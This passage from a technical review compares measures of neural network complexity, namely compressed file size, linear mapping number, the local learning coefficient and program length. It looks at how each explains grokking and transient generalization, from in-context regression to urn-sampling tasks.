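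The equal-weights example is a good objection to using the norm as a description length. It is a weaker objection to circuit efficiency, which compares norms only at equal logit size. Weight decay also penalizes the norm directly, so the norm can determine which solution training favors even if it is a poor measure of information.

Compressed size also depends on the scale of the weights when the whole network uses one bin width. In the two-weight network with output uv, the settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 compute the same function. In the second setting, a rounding error in v has ten times the effect on the output, so v needs a bin width ten times smaller, which adds about 3.3 bits per weight at a fixed range. DeMoss and colleagues note that a separate bin width for each group of parameters would compress better, but they chose one width for simplicity.

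### Counting linear mappings

Another way to describe a network is to ignore its weights and count the different calculations it performs. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) extends the number of regions to networks with smooth activation functions and calls the result the linear mapping number.

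To calculate it, they move in a straight line from one input to another, recording the outputs at 21 evenly spaced points. They measure how closely each output follows a straight line, using the squared correlation r², and average over the outputs. An average of 1 means that one linear formula covers the whole path. Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives a table of similarities, and the linear mapping number is a smooth count of the clusters in that table. If the inputs form three equal groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the number is 3.

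Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on XOR applied to five pairs of binary digits. XOR gives 1 if the two digits in a pair differ and 0 if they match. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization, roughly in proportion to the test loss. The norm had a more complicated, nonlinear relation with the test loss.

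On XOR, the linear mapping number also rose briefly after the network had generalized and then fell again, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between two generalizing solutions. It could learn all four combinations for each of the five pairs, which needs 5 × 4 = 20 mappings, or treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, which needs 5 × 3 = 15. This switch was not visible in the norm. The numbers fit the explanation well, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the network's internals to confirm it.

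The linear mapping number depends on where one measures it. These results use the path from the first hidden layer to the output. The number leveled off soon after memorization and didn't reflect the later change when it was measured from the embedding or the second hidden layer. It is also low before training, when the network is almost linear, so a low value alone isn't enough to identify a generalizing solution.

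Liu and colleagues interpret the number of linear mappings as information, because the network could be stored as that many mappings. But reconstructing the network would also require knowing which mapping applies to which input, and the count leaves out the bits needed to specify this. Those bits could make up much of the description of a memorizing solution with irregular boundaries between regions.

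### Why the LLC is a description length

File size and the local learning coefficient (LLC) both depend on how precisely the parameters must be specified. If many nearby settings work almost equally well, the sender can choose one that takes fewer bits to write down. Urdshals and colleagues used this idea to construct a code with a provable length.

The sender and receiver agree on an architecture and on a finite list of the probability distributions it can represent, chosen so that every other distribution is within a tolerance ε of one on the list. A distribution gets a short code if a large volume of parameter settings produces something close to it. Its code length is

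log(total parameter volume / volume within ε)

Since the volume within ε shrinks as ε^λ, where λ is the LLC, this length grows as λ log(1/ε).

The tolerance then has to balance two costs. With n examples, an error of ε per example adds about nε nats to the description of the data. Ignoring constants, the total extra length is

nε + λ log(1/ε)

which is smallest at ε = λ/n. Substituting this value gives λ log n plus terms that don't grow with n. For λ = 10 and 1,000 examples, the leading term is 69 nats, or about 100 bits. A finer tolerance would cost more bits without improving the fit much, because a finite sample already leaves an error of order 1/n in the best-fitting distribution.

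The LLC is therefore the leading term of a description length, but the architecture defines the description language, so a function with a short program can have a long code if few parameter settings produce it. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to bzip2 compression, which assigns short codes to repeated patterns regardless of how much parameter volume they occupy.

To connect the theorem to practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument about rounding. If a network has d parameters, the number of bits needed per parameter should be about

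(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

The argument compares the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but equal volumes don't guarantee that one fits inside the other. A region 10 units long and 0.1 units wide has the same area as a square with sides of 1 unit, yet the square doesn't fit inside the region.

### Compression of the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and measured how much they could compress the model before its loss rose by 0.5.

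| Compression method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimize the loss | higher LLC, less compressible; linear fits with R² of 0.98 or more over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | same direction, worse linear fits |
| Lower-rank weight matrices | mostly the same direction; levels off late in training for the largest model |
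| Noise proportional to each weight | higher LLC mostly means less tolerance of noise |
| Noise of the same size on every weight | no simple relation |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | results too irregular to compare |

The fit for the first method is good across a wide range of model sizes, but each line covers only part of a training run. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits, and their rounding method failed on the last checkpoint of the 14- and 70-million-parameter models. In most models, the LLC estimate also rose smoothly during training, and plotting compressibility against training step gave similar curves. Any other quantity that rises smoothly during training could therefore correlate well with compressibility.

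The formula for bits per parameter gives unrealistic results when applied to the estimated LLCs, which were in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With an LLC of 500, a billion parameters and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives 0.0000005 bits per parameter, whereas rounding each weight separately to one of two or more values takes at least one bit per parameter. Urdshals and colleagues regard the LLC estimates as unrealistically low and sensitive to the sampler's settings, so they compare LLCs only within a single model. The LLC is also defined in the limit where the tolerance ε goes to zero, and 0.5 is far from that limit.

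### Noise tolerance in the hand-built network

The Pythia checkpoints are successive stages of the same kind of training run. None of the comparisons pairs a memorizing solution with a generalizing one at the same training loss, so close agreement between compressibility and the LLC across the family doesn't establish that they would rank such a pair the same way.

In the hand-built network for x₁x₂ with 512 training examples, the memorizing solution has an LLC of 256 and the generalizing solution has an LLC of 18, but both have a Hessian trace of 12. Their traces are equal, so small random noise in the weights raises both losses by the same amount, about 0.0006 for a standard deviation of 0.01. The two solutions would look equally compressible in a test of noise tolerance, although their LLCs differ by a factor of 14. Small random rounding errors have the same effect as noise, so the solutions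 would also tie on how coarsely their weights can be rounded.

Compressing the weights afterwards breaks the tie. The generalizing solution's file would be much smaller because it has only 16 nonzero parameters, while all 6,144 parameters of the memorizing solution are nonzero. DeMoss and colleagues included this compression step in their procedure. The rounding tests on Pythia do not include it, because they count the values each weight needs but not how often those values repeat.

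With equal training losses, file size and the LLC therefore both favor the generalizing solution, while noise tolerance alone predicts no switch.

### Longer programs with a lower LLC

File size and the LLC can also rank solutions differently when a solution contains extra code that corrects errors. This code makes the description longer, but it can make the solution less sensitive to changes in its parameters. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies this effect in Turing machines, simple idealized computers whose programs are lists of symbols.

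They turn a program into a point in a continuous space by allowing misreadings. Each parameter is the probability of a particular misreading, and a new random draw decides the outcome every time the machine reads the symbol. The original program is the point where all these probabilities are zero. Suppose the program still gives the right answer after any combination of up to C misreadings. A wrong answer then takes at least C + 1 of them, so its probability grows no faster than the (C + 1)th power of the parameters. The loss behaves like the square of that probability. For d possible misreadings, this gives

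LLC ≤ d/(2(C + 1))

Without error correction, the limit is d/2. Correcting any single misreading halves it.

One of their examples is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread a symbol in its program. When the machine runs for two steps on six short strings, 24 of these misreadings can't change any answer on their own. If only those 24 can occur, the LLC is at most 6, compared with the general limit of 12.

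A simplified case shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a generalizing program has 100 bits and a memorizing program has 120. If the machine misreads a bit with a small probability w, it gives a wrong answer on some input with about the same probability. The loss grows as w², so each bit adds ½ to the LLC. Now suppose 30 more bits of code make the machine read each original bit three times and take a majority vote. A wrong answer then requires two misreadings, which have a probability of about 3w². The loss grows as w⁴, so each original bit adds only ¼. The voting code is not protected, so each of its bits still adds ½.

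| Program | Length in bits | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | 100 | 50 |
| Generalizing, with voting | 130 | 40 |
| Memorizing | 120 | 60 |
| Memorizing, with voting | 150 | 45 |

Description length and the LLC disagree if training reaches the generalizing program without voting and the memorizing program with voting. The generalizing program is then 50 bits shorter, but the memorizing program has the lower LLC. At equal loss, description length predicts a switch toward generalizing, as in grokking, while the LLC predicts a switch toward memorizing. If the memorizing program fits better by 0.01 nats per example, description length predicts transience, with memorizing replacing generalizing at about 3,470 examples. The LLC predicts memorizing at every sample size.

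The reversal depends on comparing a program corrected by voting with an uncorrected one. If both programs use voting, the generalizing one is simpler by both measures, and the measures differ only in when the switch occurs. At the same loss gap, the 20-bit difference in length puts the switch at about 1,390 examples, and the LLC difference of 5 puts it at about 4,170. With enough data, a Bayesian learner with access to all four programs would favor the versions with voting, so the reversal occurs only if something keeps training from finding the corrected generalizing program.

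Extra code can also raise the LLC. In this example, 60 bits of unprotected voting code would raise the generalizing program's LLC from 50 to 55. Murfet and Troiani stress that the effect depends on which errors are possible. For example, if the machine can misread the instruction for its last step, no later step can correct the mistake.

Unlike these machines, a neural network can't correct an error by reading a weight three times, because a perturbed weight has the same wrong value every time the network uses it. To tolerate the error, the network would need several separate copies of a calculation and a way to combine them that ignores a faulty copy. It is unknown whether training favors such redundancy, and whether it does so more in memorizing or in generalizing solutions. An experiment could add redundant copies to one solution without changing its outputs, then measure its compressed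 size and LLC.

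## In-context linear regression measured by the local learning coefficient

In transience, the memorizing solution fits better, so it matters how much the two solutions differ in complexity as well as which one is more complex. Carroll and colleagues compared the two solutions' losses and local learning coefficients (LLCs) on in-context linear regression at 24 levels of task diversity.

### The task and its two predictors

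Each task is a vector t of eight coefficients from a standard normal distribution. To make a training sequence, Carroll and colleagues picked one of the M tasks in the pool at random and generated 16 examples from it. An example consists of a vector x of eight random inputs and a target

y = t·x + noise

where the noise has variance 0.125. The transformer never sees t. It predicts each target from the examples before it, and its loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 positions.

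The generalizing solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

t̂ = (XᵀX + 0.125·I)⁻¹XᵀY

where X holds the inputs seen so far, Y holds their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is the best estimate if the task could be any draw from the normal distribution, and it does not depend on the pool.

The memorizing solution is the posterior mean over the M tasks, a weighted average of the stored vectors:

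t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ, with wₘ ∝ exp(−Eₘ/0.25)

Here Eₘ is the sum of task m's squared errors on the examples so far, and the weights add up to 1.

For example, suppose each task has one coefficient, the pool contains the tasks 1 and −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 0.5/1.125 ≈ 0.44. The memorizing solution puts almost all its weight on the task 1 and estimates 0.999. The memorizing solution is almost exactly right if the sequence came from the pool, but ridge regression is much closer if it came from a new task with coefficient 0.5.

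The memorizing solution has the lower population loss because the population consists only of sequences from the pool. In grokking, the population includes equations outside the training set, which a memorizing solution gets wrong. Here the network stores tasks, not individual sequences, so its predictions also work on new sequences from those tasks, and no predictor has a lower expected loss on them. Its advantage over ridge regression is largest early in a sequence and shrinks as the pool grows. Three examples give ridge regression no information about five of the eight directions in t, but they are usually enough to recognize one task out of 32.

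### Estimating the LLC

The estimator builds on the volume law V(ε) ∝ ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Suppose a sampler visits nearby parameters with probability proportional to exp(−b × rise in loss). Larger rises are less probable, but more parameters produce them. These two effects balance at an average rise of λ/b, which gives the estimator from Lau and colleagues:

LLC estimate = b × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss of the trained parameters)

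For the loss w₁² + w₂², the average rise at b = 30 is 1/30, so the estimate is 1, the correct value.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on a random batch of data, pulls them toward their trained values and adds random noise. Carroll and colleagues used these settings for every network:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Multiplier b | 30 |
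| Step size (also the variance of the noise) | 0.00005 |
| Strength of the pull toward the trained parameters | 0.01 |
| Independent chains | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000, with the first 2,500 discarded |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 |

The theory recommends b = n/log n, or about 8 million for the 154 million sequences in a full training run. Carroll and colleagues used b = 30, the largest value at which the estimate was insensitive to the step size. At that value, an LLC estimate of 30 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 1, which is eight times the noise variance. The sampler may therefore explore well beyond the small rises in loss that define the LLC.

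Short chains also underestimate the contribution of nearly flat directions. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with any curvature, however slight, should add ½ to the estimate once the chain is long enough. Direct calculation with these settings gives about 99% of that contribution for a curvature of 1, but only 38% for 0.1 and 5% for 0.01.

No theorem guarantees that the sampler converges on a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, which even linear networks with two or more layers violate. They tested five samplers on such networks, whose LLCs are known exactly. The most accurate was a variant that adapts its step size to each parameter. Carroll and colleagues did not use this variant.

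The LLC estimate also depends on the strength of the pull, and Cullen and colleagues found a log-linear relation between the two. Even with the same settings for every network, one chain length can suit some networks better than others.

### A ranking that depends on task diversity

The main experiments used a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps without weight decay. By the end, the networks behaved like the memorizing solution for M up to 128, like ridge regression for M of 362 or more, and somewhere in between at M = 182 and 256. Transience was clear for M from 16 to 128, where the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again.

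Carroll and colleagues took the LLC of ridge regression from a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. The memorizing networks had a lower LLC than this when M was small. Their LLC rose with M, crossed the ridge value around the onset of transience and leveled off above M = 32. The LLC therefore gives no general ranking of memorizing and generalizing on this task, and each ordering predicts a different course of training:

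| Task diversity | Memorizing solution compared with ridge | Predicted course | Observed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower loss, lower LLC | straight to memorizing | straight to memorizing, with a partial detour toward ridge at M = 6 and 8 |
| Intermediate | lower loss, higher LLC | ridge, then memorizing | ridge, then memorizing, for M from 16 to 128 |
| High | slightly lower loss, LLC expected to be much higher | ridge, then memorizing after very long training | ridge until the end, from M = 362 |

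The theory also predicts that the switch comes later as M grows. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 2,570 for M = 16, 3,180 for M = 32 and 14,700 for M = 128. This supports the prediction, although the learning rate was still increasing throughout, so the steps do not represent equal amounts of learning.

The LLC cannot explain the size of these delays if every sequence counts as one sample in the Δλ log n formula. At M = 128, the network had seen about 15 million sequences when it began to move away from ridge regression. A rough calculation for the ideal predictors gives the memorizing solution an advantage of at least 25 nats per sequence, or about 140 nats per parameter in total. An LLC is at most half the number of parameters, so the complexity term λ log n is at most about 8 nats per parameter at that point. A Bayesian learner would have switched much earlier. The LLC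 can still predict the direction of the switch, but predicting its timing requires a further assumption about how little of the evidence gradient descent uses, such as the discount that Wurgaft and colleagues apply.

### How secure is the crossing?

The ranking at low M depends on the least reliable estimates. Carroll and colleagues report that the sampling chains for the final low-M networks had not fully converged. Each chain starts at the trained parameters, so if the loss was still climbing when sampling ended, the estimates are too low. Correcting them would raise the memorizing solution's LLC and could move the crossing to a smaller M. Most of the other chains looked stable. The average loss changed by less than 2% between early and late samples in 22 of the 25 checkpoints examined.

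The comparison also uses trained networks as substitutes for the ideal predictors. At high M no network reached the memorizing solution, so its LLC there is unknown. The LLC depends on the data distribution, and the networks were trained on different data. At M = 32, for example, the memorizing network was trained on 32 tasks and the ridge network on unlimited tasks, but the theory requires the LLCs of both solutions on the same 32 tasks.

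It is unclear why the LLC estimate levels off above M = 32. If the LLC itself levels off, only the shrinking loss gap can explain the growing delay at higher M. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may only partly implement the memorizing solution. The plateau could also be an artifact of the sampler. A direction that affects only one stored task affects 1/M of the sequences, so its average curvature shrinks as M grows. When a direction is very flat, a short sampling chain gives it a contribution to the estimate proportional to its curvature. With M such directions, each with curvature proportional to 1/M, the total contribution stays constant. Running much longer chains would show whether this causes the plateau.

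Some evidence suggests that memorized tasks do occupy flat directions. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a three-block transformer on a similar regression task until it had lost much of its ability to generalize. They then kept only the directions in parameter space that most affected the network's outputs. In the feedforward layer of the second block, this made predictions worse on memorized tasks but recovered about half of the lost performance on new ones. Doing the same in the attention layer only made predictions worse. The memorizing network therefore still contained part of the generalizing solution.

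If memorizing is more complex than ridge regression, the LLC should rise when a network shifts from ridge regression to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues saw such a rise at some of the lower intermediate values of M, near the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest. At higher intermediate values, the rise was weaker or absent. The LLC was falling in all the networks at about that stage of training, which may have hidden a rise. The estimates also come from networks that were still changing and may not have been at a minimum of the loss.

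### The missing switch at high task diversity

The memorizing solution has a slightly lower loss at every finite M, so the theory predicts that enough data will always produce a switch to it. Carroll and colleagues saw no switch when M was 362 or higher. They suggest that the networks may have trained for too short a time, lost their ability to change, been unable to represent the memorizing solution, or not followed the Bayesian theory.

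Limited capacity may play some part, since smaller transformers stopped switching at slightly lower task diversity. The 362 tasks contain only 2,896 coefficients and the network has 2.65 million parameters, but the network also has to compare each task with the examples and combine the results.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found stronger evidence for a capacity limit on a related task. The sequences came from a pool of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The generalizing solution counts which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, while the memorizing solution identifies the chain and uses its memorized probabilities.

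The transformer memorized without first learning to count transitions when there were fewer than about 94 chains. With more chains, it generalized first and memorized later, after a delay that grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the delay would be four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and it would become infinite at a limit of 7,000. Extrapolating the share of chains memorized gave a similar limit of about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that recalls the probabilities lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

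A capacity limit would make the missing switch consistent with the accuracy-complexity explanation. The score applies only to solutions the network can represent, and above the limit its best memorizing solution no longer has a lower loss than the generalizing one. One could test this on regression by enlarging only the layers that recall the tasks. If capacity is the obstacle, switches should then appear at M = 362 and above.

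### Transience without a complexity term

Ridge regression eventually disappears because the memorizing solution has lower loss, so complexity isn't needed to explain this. It is harder to explain why training reaches ridge regression first. According to the LLC account, ridge regression comes first because it is simpler, but the network might just learn it faster.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) developed this idea for an item-labeling task. Each item has a fixed label, which the network can either memorize or copy from an example in the context. The paper treats the two strategies as separate circuits whose outputs are summed. Whichever circuit learns first reduces the loss, which leaves a smaller gradient for the other.

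In the experiments, the time needed to memorize grew as the 0.7th power of the number of items, while the time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to the context length. The model should therefore learn copying first when the number of items exceeds a threshold proportional to the context length to the power 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. The memorizing circuit had enough capacity for all the items, so limited capacity could not explain the threshold.

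Their explanation of why copying later fades does include a complexity term. If w is the strength of the copying circuit, the loss after it forms is approximately

c·e^(−w) + ½μw²

where c falls as the other circuit memorizes, and μ is the strength of an extra penalty on the copying circuit. With μ = 0.001, the best w is 5.25 at c = 1, 0.57 at c = 0.001 and 0.01 at c = 0.00001. Without the penalty, w never shrinks and copying persists. This is a norm penalty applied to one part of the network. It can't explain the transience that Carroll and colleagues observed, because they used no weight decay.

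In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues found that the two strategies are not always separate. Their two-layer transformer learned to label handwritten characters, first by in-context learning and later by the hybrid strategy, which recalls a character's label but needs that label to appear in the context. Both strategies used almost the same second layer. When they took checkpoints from after the initial plateau and replaced the second layer with the one from the end of training, the network's behavior barely changed. The switch between strategies happened in the first layer, where attention moved from the previous item to the current one.

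The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network made little progress from scratch, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues conclude that the hybrid strategy, which develops more slowly, helps build a circuit that in-context learning can use first.

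They reproduced the sequence in a small mathematical model with two mechanisms that share some parameters and compete through others. The first mechanism is learned faster but cannot bring the loss to zero, so the second eventually replaces it. When they removed this disadvantage, the first mechanism persisted. Based on the model, they changed the real data so that the example in the context was identical to the character the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either.

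The accuracy-complexity explanation also predicts that a simpler solution will persist if it fits equally well, so this result does not count against a complexity term. The small model doesn't fully separate speed from complexity either. Its second mechanism is slower because its own part has 160 parameters, compared with 20 for the first, so a parameter count would also rank it as more complex.

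### Experiments that could separate speed from complexity

Separating the two explanations requires changing how fast a network learns a solution without changing the solution's loss or LLC. Gibson and colleagues did this on Markov chains by shrinking the gradient for one component of the generalizing circuit. The network then needed roughly twice as many chains to generalize first. If only loss and the LLC mattered, that number would not have changed, so learning speed must at least contribute to it.

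They also raised the threshold tenfold by telling the network which chain each sequence came from. This is weaker evidence for speed, because the memorizing solution no longer has to identify the chain from the sequence, which may make it simpler as well as faster to learn.

The direct counterpart of the gradient experiment in linear regression is to slow down ridge regression. If this moved the onset of transience to a higher M while the LLCs still crossed at the same M, the crossing could not determine the onset. If the onset did not move, that would favor the LLC account.

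Training from a network that already memorizes would also test the explanations. Singh and colleagues took networks that had fully learned the hybrid strategy and continued training them on data that normally produces in-context learning first, but in-context learning did not appear. This is expected if the order depends on which strategy forms first, though a complexity account could still attribute the failure to a barrier between the solutions.

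A more informative version would train a memorizing regression network on a fixed set of sequences. The set would be small enough that ridge regression has the better Bayesian score, but too large for the network to store the sequences themselves. If the network returned to ridge regression even though ridge regression has a higher loss on this set, learning speed alone could not explain the change.

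## In-context tasks measured by program length

Carroll and colleagues could estimate the LLC only for trained transformers, so they had no value for the memorizing solution in pools where training never produced it. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by writing both solutions as computer programs and measuring each program's length. They then put the lengths into an equation that predicts when a transformer switches from one solution to the other.

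### Three in-context problems

They trained small transformers on three problems, each with a fixed pool of D tasks:

- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own proportions of m types of ball. The transformer sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next draw. The memorizing solution averages the stored urns, weighting each by how well it explains the draws. The generalizing solution adds 1 to the count of each type and divides by the new total. If 4 of 10 balls are red and there are eight types, it gives red a probability of 5/18, or 0.28.
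- **Linear regression.** The two solutions are the same as in the experiments with the LLC: a weighted average of stored tasks, and ridge regression.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item, a list of random numbers with a fixed label of 0 or 1. The transformer sees noisy copies of several items with their labels, then one more noisy copy without a label. The memorizing solution compares this last copy with the stored items and ignores the rest of the sequence. The generalizing solution compares it with the labeled copies in the sequence and takes the label from the closest matches.

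### From code to bits

Wurgaft and colleagues used compressed file size as an upper bound on the length of each solution's shortest program. They took the Python code for each solution, removed comments and unnecessary spaces, and added any arrays of numbers the code needs. They stored each array as differences between successive numbers, which helps compression if the numbers follow a pattern. They then ran four compressors (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and kept the smallest result.

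The memorizing program has to store the proportions of every urn in the pool. With eight types of ball and 32 bits per number, 64 urns take 16,384 bits before compression, and 4,096 urns take about a million. Compression saves little because the proportions are independent random numbers. The generalizing program stores no urns, so its length is the same for any pool.

The length of the memorizing program also depends on the precision of the stored numbers. Storing them at 16 bits instead of 32 would nearly halve the program's length for a large pool. A proportion estimated from n draws is accurate to roughly 1/√n, which justifies storing about ½ log₂ n bits, or 10 bits after a million draws. At 32 bits, much of the program's length would therefore encode digits that the training data could not determine.

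### The fitted equation

If K_mem and K_gen are the two program lengths in bits and ΔL is the memorizing solution's advantage in loss, then after N training updates

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

The left-hand term is the discounted evidence from training, where α sets how quickly the value of further updates diminishes and γ sets the term's overall scale. The new parameter, β, comes from a prior that gives a program of length K a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). With β = 1, every extra bit halves the prior probability, while a smaller β penalizes long programs less.

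Besides the switch point, the equation predicts the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two solutions' outputs. It converts the log odds into a weight between 0 and 1 for the memorizing solution. At log odds of 1, for example, the weight is 0.73. If the memorizing solution gives red a probability of 0.9 and the generalizing solution gives it 0.5, the predicted output is 0.79.

This makes the overall scale of the complexity term easier to identify. Doubling both the evidence and the complexity gap does not change the switch time, but it makes the transition more abrupt. Data on the whole transition can therefore rule out some values of γ that the switch time alone would allow.

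### A close fit with three parameters

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers with 11 pool sizes from 4 to 4,096 and repeated this for different context lengths, task dimensions and widths of the transformer's MLP layers. Each combination produced a map of the transformer's behavior by pool size and training time. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the settings and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 maps, the average results were:

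| Problem | Fit to the transformer's predictions | Correlation between the predicted weight and the transformer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The "position" in the last column is a relative distance, which is 0 if the transformer's outputs match the generalizing solution and 1 if they match the memorizing one. The equation was not fitted to these distances, so the high correlations are good evidence that it captures the transition between the two solutions.

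The fit covers only part of training and only familiar tasks. An untrained transformer matches neither solution, yet the equation would give nearly all the weight to the generalizing one because its program is shorter. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the equation only once a mixture of the two solutions describes the transformer reasonably well. They also compare predictions on sequences from the training pool, where the two solutions often give similar predictions if the pool is large, so even a wrong weight can fit the outputs well.

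### Other measures that would fit

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation by removing its free parameters. Without α, it predicted that transformers would memorize much too quickly, and without β, it penalized complexity too heavily. These tests support the form of the equation, but they all use program length to measure complexity, so they don't show that program length fits better than other measures.

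For large pools, the number of stored values would probably fit about as well as program length in bits. Once the array makes up most of the memorizing program, the program's length is roughly 32 bits times the number of stored values. The substitution therefore changes the complexity term by a nearly constant factor, which γ and β can partly absorb.

The prediction that switch time grows faster than linearly with task diversity has the same limitation, because a rough calculation suggests that many measures would have predicted this trend. The observed switch times in balls and urns did follow it. To get switches in the largest pools they tested, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for up to 2 million updates with 256 urns and 10 million with 512.

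With eight types of ball and 128 draws, learning an urn's proportions from the sequence costs the generalizing solution about 9 nats. The memorizing solution only has to identify the urn, which costs at most log D. Its advantage per sequence is therefore about 6.2 nats with 16 urns and 3.5 nats with 256. Suppose that each program contains 8,000 bits of code and β is 0.6. Three complexity measures then give these increases when the pool becomes 16 times larger:

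| Complexity gap | Increase in evidence needed | Increase in training time if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Program length, with β = 0.6 | 18-fold | about 320-fold |
| Number of stored values | 29-fold | about 830-fold |
| Constant | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |

Faster-than-linear growth counts against a constant complexity gap, but it doesn't distinguish program length from a simple count of stored values.

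### Counting parameters without fitting any

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) applied such a count to the same balls-and-urns problem in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. An urn with m types of ball has m − 1 independent proportions, so the memorizing solution has D(m − 1) parameters. The generalizing solution belongs to a family of linear maps with m² parameters, which take the counts of each type to the prediction for each type.

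For an ideal Bayesian learner that has seen N sequences of T draws, they derived the extra loss from not yet knowing the urns exactly:

extra loss per draw ≈ D(m − 1)/(2NT)

The learner therefore needs many more draws than there are parameters before it can use the memorizing solution well. This extra loss adds up to ½D(m − 1) log N over training, which is the penalty for an LLC of half the number of parameters. So for an ideal learner that knows the form of the problem, the LLC and the parameter count give the same penalty for memorizing.

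Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers on fixed sets of sequences and stopped when the validation loss was lowest. With no fitted parameters, the theory correctly predicted how the data needed for memorizing scales. When they plotted the loss against the number of draws per parameter, the curves for different pools lined up, which means the data needed for memorizing grew linearly with the number of urns.

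This linear growth is compatible with the faster growth that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, because Cagnetta and Christensen count distinct sequences in a fixed training set, while Wurgaft and colleagues count updates, each with new sequences. With 256 urns, 100,000 updates supply about 400,000 draws for each number the memorizing solution has to store, yet Wurgaft and colleagues trained 20 times longer to obtain a switch. The delay therefore seems to depend heavily on how efficiently training uses the data, as well as on how much information the solution contains.

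### Network width and the exponent β

The fitted β falls exponentially as the MLP layers get wider. Wider transformers memorize at higher task diversity, which Wurgaft and colleagues interpret as a weaker penalty on complexity. The programs are the same for every width, so program length can't explain this change. The equation fits the change only because β is refitted for each width.

Small changes in β have large effects. For a memorizing program with 64 urns, again assuming 8,000 bits of code in each program, the penalty on memorizing is:

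| β | Penalty on memorizing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11,357 nats |
| 0.8 | 1,322 nats |
| 0.6 | 145 nats |

If α is 0.5, lowering β from 0.8 to 0.6 makes the switch happen about 80 times earlier. Predicting the switch time for a new width therefore requires an accurate value of β for that width. The exponential trend could supply this value, but it comes from the transformers' behavior, not from the programs.

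The exponent β can change the size of the complexity gap but not its sign. If the memorizing program is longer, K_mem^β is larger than K_gen^β for every positive β, so no choice of the three parameters can make memorizing the simpler solution.

### The factor of five

The fixed sign caused a problem in three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items. In small pools, the two solutions had almost the same loss and about the same program length, so the equation did not strongly favor either one. But the transformers behaved very much like the memorizing solution.

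Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the generalizing program's length by five in these three conditions only. The equation then fitted well, although it still gave memorizing too little weight in some small pools. They call the correction heuristic and the mismatch a limitation of their complexity measure.

The correction is large enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose both programs have 8,000 bits of code and the memorizing program also stores four items of 16 numbers, or 2,048 bits. With β = 0.6, the original lengths favor the generalizing solution by 22 nats, but the corrected lengths favor the memorizing solution by 225 nats. The memorizing program would remain simpler for pools of up to about 62 items, whereas without the correction it is longer at every pool size.

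One explanation is that code and stored data differ in how hard they are to implement in a transformer. A few items are easy to store in the weights, but to use a label from the context, attention has to find the matching item and copy its label. In Python, both solutions use nearly the same formula for comparing items, so they need similar amounts of code. A bit of this code adds as much to program length as a bit of stored data.

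Wurgaft and colleagues exclude PyTorch, a software library, from the compressed files because every program relies on it. This could cause similar errors. They acknowledge that some of the library's basic operations may be easier for a transformer to implement than others. Ridge regression, for example, needs only a short command to invert a matrix, but a transformer has to approximate the result with its own layers. Program length may therefore understate how complex the generalizing solution is for a transformer in regression too.

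Wurgaft and colleagues introduced the factor after seeing the mismatch, and only where it was needed, so the good fit in these conditions is weak evidence for program length. A stronger test would estimate separate penalties for code and data on one problem, then use the same penalties to predict the other two.

### Agreement and disagreement with the LLC

On linear regression, program length and the LLC agree that the generalizing solution is simpler at intermediate task diversity. Both therefore predict that a transformer approaches ridge regression first and memorizes later. They disagree about small pools and about how quickly the complexity gap grows:

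| Measure | Small pools | Larger pools |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | generalizing is slightly simpler | gap grows roughly in proportion to the pool |
| LLC estimates | memorizing is simpler | generalizing is simpler; the memorizing estimate levels off above 32 tasks |
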